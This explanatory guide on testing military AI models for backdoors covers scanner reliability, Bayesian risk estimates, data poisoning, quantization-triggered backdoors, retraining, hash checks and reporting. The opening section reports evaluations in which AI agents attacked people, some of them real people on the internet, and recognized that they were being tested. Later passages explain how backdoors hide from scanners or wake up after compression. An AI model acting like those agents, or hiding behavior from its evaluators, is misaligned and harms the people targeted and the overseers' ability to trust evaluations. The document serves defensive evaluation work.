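| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
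| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The software tools returned fabricated results, and GPT-6 Astra's output stated this in 89% of its runs, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for the other models. GPT-6 Astra's attacks may therefore not show what it would do on the real internet.

Anthropic's newer models attacked much less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognizing the test. They recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even if the model says its surroundings are simulated. Mythos 5's mistake about the maintainer supports this advice, because a model that harms only people it considers simulated is still dangerous if it misjudges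 who is real.

Good behavior is harder to interpret. A model may recognize a test without saying so in its reasoning, so a lack of such remarks does not show that it believed the scenario was real. UK AISI has also warned that its tests might not catch a sophisticated model that sabotages work only when it is confident of success.

### Realistic tests and field comparisons

The usual remedy is to make tests harder to recognize. For the report-writing model, the office could use requests from real analysts, with their abbreviations and spelling mistakes, and give the model the same instructions and software tools it will have in service. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test setup whose transcripts the models could not reliably distinguish from real use.

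The office can check its own tests in a similar way. It could mix test transcripts with transcripts from a supervised trial and ask the delivered model which are which. If the model's ROC-AUC is close to 0.5, it at least can't easily recognize the tests. Both sets should come from the delivered model, because mixing models could distort the result. Li and colleagues found that the choice of model that wrote a transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in how test-like it seemed.

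Realistic tests are risky when the model can take actions. AISI's July tests were realistic partly because they used the real internet, which is also how real people became targets. The replays that followed were safe, but GPT-6 Astra usually identified them as artificial. An office testing an agent should isolate it from outside systems, even though the results will be less certain.

The office can compare test behavior with field behavior, as the West Virginia researchers did, instead of building a perfect imitation of field conditions. For the vehicle classifier, it can record images and answers during a field trial, then run the same images on its test computers. It can also slip some of its test images into the field system. The answers should match, apart from a few borderline cases that change because of hardware differences. If many answers change, the software is responding to something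 other than the image.

A language model can respond differently to the same request, so the office has to compare error rates. Suppose the report-writing model leaves out a launcher in 1% of 2,000 test reports and 3% of 2,000 reports from the trial. Chance is very unlikely to explain that difference, but harder requests in the trial might. The office should run the same requests in both settings before it suspects that the model recognizes the test.

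Someone also has to establish the right answers for the field images. Analysts who rely on the model to find launchers may never notice the ones it misses, so independent reviewers should examine a random sample of the original images. Even then, the comparison covers only what happened during the trial. If the adversary never displayed its roof pattern in that time, a classifier with the backdoor would behave identically in both settings.

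## Deciding on a delivery and checking later versions

Once the tests are over, the program office has several imperfect results and one decision to make. Suppose the vehicle classifier has a backdoor that the relabeling audit would catch with a probability of 18%, the scan 50%, and the behavioral tests 5%. If the three checks succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one catches it is:

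1 − (1 − 0.18) × (1 − 0.50) × (1 − 0.05) = 61%

The chance is only 50% if the scan already catches everything the other two would.

### How much checks overlap

Different checks often catch the same backdoors because some backdoors are easier to find by any method. Suppose half of the backdoors an attacker might plant have an obvious trigger, such as a bright square, and half have a faint one spread over the whole image. The scan catches all the obvious ones, the audit catches 36% of them and the behavioral tests catch 10%, but no check catches the faint ones. Averaged over both kinds, the checks still catch 50%, 18% and 5% of backdoors, but together they catch only 50%.

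*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests a combination of two methods for finding poisoned training images. In one test on ordinary photographs, the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time. One method had an ROC-AUC of 0.545, little better than guessing, and the other apparently flagged nothing, so the combination also scored 0.545.

A behavioral test and a check of the weights can also complement each other well. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* describes six backdoored adapters that a behavioral test missed with one set of prompts but a check of the weights caught. However, the weight check's threshold was the highest score among the clean adapters tested, and one of the six exceeded it by only about 1%, so the combination might do worse on new adapters.

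Reese and colleagues report that the best detectors in TrojAI tended to agree with each other, with an average correlation between their outputs of 0.68 to 0.87, depending on the round and the set of models. For the December 2020 image round, a weighted combination of 17 detectors had a cross-entropy of 0.171 on the holdout models, better than the best single detector's 0.293. For the August 2020 round, a similar combination of 12 detectors scored 0.267 on the models used to choose the weights but 0.716 on the holdout models, worse than answering "50%" every time.

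A small but varied set of detectors can be enough. Five detectors from three teams, combined differently, did almost as well on the December holdout models as all 17 did.

The office can measure the overlap by running all its scanners on the same deliberately backdoored reference models. Suppose one scanner catches 25 of 50 models, another catches 20, and both catch 18 of the same models. Together they catch 27, or 54%. Multiplying their separate miss rates of 50% and 60% would have given a combined miss rate of 30%, or 70% caught.

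### From an alarm to the chance of a backdoor

To decide on a delivery after an alarm, the office needs the chance that the model has a backdoor, which is different from the detection probability. The office can calculate that chance with Bayes' rule, using the starting chance p that a delivered model has a backdoor, the detection probability d and the false alarm rate f.

chance of a backdoor after an alarm = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

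Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scan catches 88% of backdoors and wrongly flags 2% of sound models. Of 100,000 delivered models, 100 have backdoors, and the scan flags 88 of them. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 sound models. Only 88 of the 2,086 flagged models, about 4%, have backdoors. The scan clears 97,914 models, 12 of which have backdoors, so a clean result lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,000.

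| Starting chance | After an alarm (2% false alarms) | After an alarm (21% false alarms) | After a clean result (2% false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% | 0.4% | About 1 in 8,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 31% | 4% | About 1 in 800 |
| 1 in 10 | 83% | 32% | About 1 in 75 |

The table includes a false alarm rate of 21% because Microsoft's language-model scanner, the source of the 88% detection rate, was tested on only 13 sound models, which could not rule out a false alarm rate that high. The detection rate is uncertain too. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) found that several image scanners detected far fewer backdoors at low poisoning rates than their original papers had reported at higher ones. Backdoors that affected only one class were also harder to find than those that affected every class, so an office worried only about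 missile launchers would face the harder case. If the scan caught only 50% of backdoors, a clean result would lower a 1 in 1,000 chance of a backdoor to about 1 in 2,000.

The starting chance is the least certain number in the calculation because nobody has counted backdoors in defense deliveries. Counterintelligence staff can judge who had access to the data and a reason to alter it, but their estimates could reasonably differ by a factor of ten or more. The office should therefore repeat the calculation with a low and a high starting chance. If both lead to the same decision, the office doesn't need to settle which is right.

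### What to do after an alarm

The office should first preserve the evidence by copying the weights, code, training data and labeling record to storage that nobody can alter, computing their hashes, and saving the scanner's settings and random seeds. It should also tell the prime contractor to keep all the subcontractors' records, without revealing which label or trigger it suspects, because a dishonest labeler who found out could delete the evidence.

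The office then repeats the scan. Trigger inversion starts from a random guess, so results can vary between runs. If only one run in five raises an alarm, luck is a likely explanation. But even if every run raises an alarm, they may all be finding the same natural weakness, so the office learns more from a different kind of scanner than from a sixth run. Suppose the first alarm raised the chance of a backdoor to 4%, and a second scanner with the same error rates also raises an alarm. If the two scanners' errors are unrelated, the chance rises to about 66%. If the second scanner wrongly flags 40% of the sound models that the first one wrongly flagged, the chance rises only to about 9%.

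Reproducing the trigger is the most valuable step. The office adds the recovered patch to new launcher images and runs them through the delivered model and several sound reference models. If the patch fools only the delivered model, the office has a serious fault it can demonstrate, and the starting chance hardly matters. The office could also paint the patch on a real vehicle's roof and photograph it from a drone to check that it works outside a computer.

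To find the source, the office can search the images labeled "civilian truck" for the patch, then look up who labeled them. That may fail, because a recovered patch can look different from the original trigger. Retraining is slower but doesn't depend on the patch's appearance. The office trains a model on 10 of the 20 batches and tests whether the patch still works. If it does, at least some of the poison is probably in those 10, and the office divides them again. If all the poison is in one batch, this takes at most five rounds. If the patch works on a model fine-tuned from the same pretrained model using only government images, the pretrained model is the more likely source.

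Next, the office inspects more images from the part of the dataset it suspects. Suppose it suspects one labeler, who labeled 4,000 images and poisoned 100 of them. Inspecting 500 of that person's images would give a 92% chance of recognizing at least one poisoned image, even if inspectors recognize only a fifth of those they see. The same 500 inspections spread over the whole dataset would give about a 5% chance.

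The office can then reject the model, have the contractor retrain it, or accept it with limits on its use. Further training can remove a backdoor that nobody has identified, but not reliably. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested this on an agent with eight billion weights in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. They planted a second backdoor, whose trigger they knew, then trained the agent to ignore that trigger. Planting the second backdoor was enough to erase about 56% of the original backdoors. In some of the others, the original trigger began to set off the new behavior instead. After the agent was trained to ignore the second trigger, the original backdoor's attack success rate was below 5% in 35 of 40 runs, although traces of the original trigger remained in at least one agent's internal signals.

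If the contractor fine-tunes the flagged vehicle classifier until the scanner no longer flags it, the backdoor may be gone, or it may just be harder to detect. Training a new model without the suspect data is still safer. The office should then repeat all its checks, including a scan with at least one scanner the contractor hasn't used.

Limiting how a model is used can make sense when the mission requires one soon and the alarm remains unexplained. The office might let analysts use the classifier to count traffic but not to search for launchers. Or it might require an analyst to review every vehicle near known launch sites that the classifier labels a civilian truck. Each limit needs an end date, because temporary exceptions easily become permanent.

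### Two costly mistakes

Rejecting a sound model wastes money and time, and accepting a backdoored one could hide a launcher. Let R be the cost of a wrong rejection, A the cost of a wrong acceptance, and p the chance of a backdoor after all the tests. Rejection has the lower expected cost when:

p × A > (1 − p) × R, or p > R / (A + R)

If a wrong rejection costs $2 million and a wrong acceptance costs $20 million, the office should reject the model when the chance of a backdoor is above about 9%. At 4%, it should accept. If a wrong acceptance costs $200 million, the threshold falls to about 1%, and the office should reject at 4%. In both cases, a $100,000 investigation that settled the question would have a lower expected cost than accepting or rejecting the model immediately, so an early alarm is usually a reason to investigate.

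These harms are hard to estimate, and rejecting a sound model can also lead to deaths. While the analysts wait for a replacement, they may have to search by hand and could miss launchers that the rejected model would have found. The office should compare the new model with whatever the analysts would use in the meantime. The decision also depends on any limits on the model's use, since these reduce the harm a backdoor could do.

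A contractor may have good grounds to contest a finding:

- The office scanned the wrong file, or prepared the images differently from the contractor.
- It chose the alarm threshold after seeing the result.
- Its reference models had a different architecture or started from a different pretrained model.
- The recovered patch fools sound models just as often.
- The relabelers disagreed about the images, or their instructions differed from the labelers'.

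Several scanners can wrongly flag the same sound model, so their agreement is not conclusive. But a high score on ordinary images is not enough to clear a flagged model.

The contractor should get the recovered patch, the scanner's settings and a fixed period to reply, but no sealed images. If the two sides still disagree, an independent laboratory can repeat the disputed test on the preserved files.

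### Is the fielded model the one the office tested?

An accepted model can still change before analysts use it. Whenever someone installs the model, the office should compute the hash of every file the classifier needs and compare it with the accepted hash. Checking only the weights would miss changes to the other files. For example, the model's answer is a number, and a small text file may link number 4 to "launcher" and number 7 to "civilian truck". If someone swapped those two names, launchers the model recognized would be labeled as civilian trucks, though the weights would be unchanged.

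*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written partly by Defense Department staff, similarly recommends procedures to verify that every site uses only the correct configurations. For a model behind a vendor's interface, the office can only send the same questions every week and look for unusual changes in the answers. The vendor could still update the model without changing those answers.

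Compressing a model produces a new file with a new hash, which complicates the comparison. Quantization, the usual method, stores each weight with fewer bits. An 8-bit weight can take only 256 values, compared with about four billion for a 32-bit one. The office should compress the accepted model itself, or repeat the contractor's compression and check that the hashes match. The Department of Defense's 2024 manual requires testers to consider the effects of compression and conversion.

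Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, show that compression can cause a backdoor scanner to fail. They planted a backdoor triggered by a small white square in two image classifiers, one of them for traffic signs, and tried five detection methods. Only Neural Cleanse detected the backdoors at full precision. After 8-bit compression it detected neither, although both still worked more than 99% of the time. On one of the full-precision models, Neural Cleanse gave the target class a patch size of 215.6, compared with a median of 282.1. After compression, it gave every class the same size, 27.9. This suggests that the patch search had failed, so the lack of an alarm was not evidence that the model was clean.

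The study covered one kind of attack and one small architecture, but it gives the office good reason to scan the full-precision model and to check that any scanner it uses on a compressed model can find a planted backdoor in that model.

Scanning only the full-precision model would leave another gap. Some backdoors stay dormant until compression, according to *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026). The attacker prepares the weights so that the small rounding errors from compression produce the harmful behavior. Before compression, the model behaves normally even when the trigger is present. In some language models, compression starts the behavior without any special input.

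The office should therefore run the original and compressed models on the same images and examine any images for which their answers differ. This can reveal behavior that compression alone switches on. It won't reveal a dormant backdoor that also needs a roof pattern, unless the images contain that pattern. To look for this kind of backdoor, the office can store the rounded weights as 32-bit numbers, keeping their rounded values, and scan the resulting model. Pandey and Ye stored their 4-bit weights this way, and Neural Cleanse still found the backdoor in the traffic-sign model. It failed on the other model, whose ordinary accuracy had fallen from 90.8% to 52.7%.

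### Testing later versions

The contract should give the office the right to retest, but the office also needs rules about when to do so. The Department of Defense requires program managers to set criteria that trigger further testing after a system enters service. Test plans must state how often developers retrain the models and which tests follow. Kapusta and colleagues recommend reassessing a system at regular intervals as well as after major changes. For the vehicle classifier, the rules might be:

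| Change | Minimum response |
|---|---|
| New computer, same files | Compare hashes; run a fixed set of images and compare the answers |
| New compression | Repeat the sealed test and scans; compare with the full-precision model |
| Retraining on the same data | Repeat the sealed test, scans and behavioral tests |
| New training images | Also relabel a random sample of the new images |
| New labeling company or pretrained model | Treat it as a new delivery |
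| No change for six months | Test on recent images from the field |

A model retrained on the same data needs the full set of tests, because even a small change in the settings can affect what it learns. The new version might label 4,750 of the 5,000 sealed images correctly, just as the old one did, but have corrected 100 old mistakes and made 100 new ones. If 20 of the new mistakes involve launchers, the loss is serious even though the score is unchanged. The office should compare the two versions image by image and withhold those results from the contractor.

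Frequent updates also cause more false alarms. If the contractor delivers a new version every month and the scan has a 2% false alarm rate, 12 sound versions have about a 22% chance of setting off at least one alarm. The office could ask for fewer, larger updates. It shouldn't raise the threshold until alarms stop, since each batch of new data gives an attacker another chance to poison the model. It should also keep the last accepted version ready to reinstall, so that an alarm about version 8 does not leave analysts without a classifier. The Department of Defense requires testers to support returning to earlier versions.

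### What a decision-maker needs to read

The official who approves the classifier may never see a scanner's output, so the evaluation report has to make the limits of the evidence clear. In August 2026, NIST published a draft guide, AI 200-2, and announced it in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). The draft sets out a four-stage method for designing an assessment (TEVV is short for test, evaluation, verification and validation) around an organization's own goals. NIST took comments until October 6, including from procurement specialists who use evaluation reports.

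Risk consultant Larry Marks (2026) explains in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* that evaluators using the framework first state their objectives, then design the assessment, take the measurements, and finally interpret and question the results. NIST does not prescribe tests that every system must pass. Marks also highlights NIST's warning about Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure can stop being useful once people treat it as a target. He wants any evaluation to explain what the evaluators hoped to learn, why they chose their measurements, which assumptions affected the results, and what they did not test.

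For the vehicle classifier, the report should also identify the exact files, give each check's detection probability and false alarm rate, and recommend a decision with any limits on use. A short statement might read:

> The office tested version 1.4 at full precision and after 8-bit compression (hashes attached). Each version labeled 95% of 5,000 sealed images correctly, with a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points. Auditors relabeled 2,000 of the 200,000 training images and found 41 errors, none of which appeared deliberate. If the training set contained 100 poisoned images that were hard to recognize, this audit had about an 18% chance of finding at least one. The backdoor scans flagged nothing. In trials, they detected 25 of 50 planted backdoors and wrongly flagged one of 50 sound models. The office did not examine the data behind the pretrained model and had too few snow images to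 measure accuracy in snow.

This statement is good evidence of the classifier's ordinary accuracy but much weaker evidence that it has no backdoor. The clean audit and scans would lower a 1 in 100 chance of a backdoor to about 1 in 240 if they work independently, or to about 1 in 200 if the scans already catch everything the audit would. Even these figures assume that an attacker would use a backdoor like the 50 the office planted.

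An official who read only "passed all tests" would not know that the scans missed half the planted backdoors. After reading the full statement, the official could reasonably approve the classifier for counting vehicles in clear weather and require analysts to check its answers when they search for launchers. The statement does not support using the classifier in snow. More scanning would not change that, so the office should photograph vehicles in snow before asking for wider approval.
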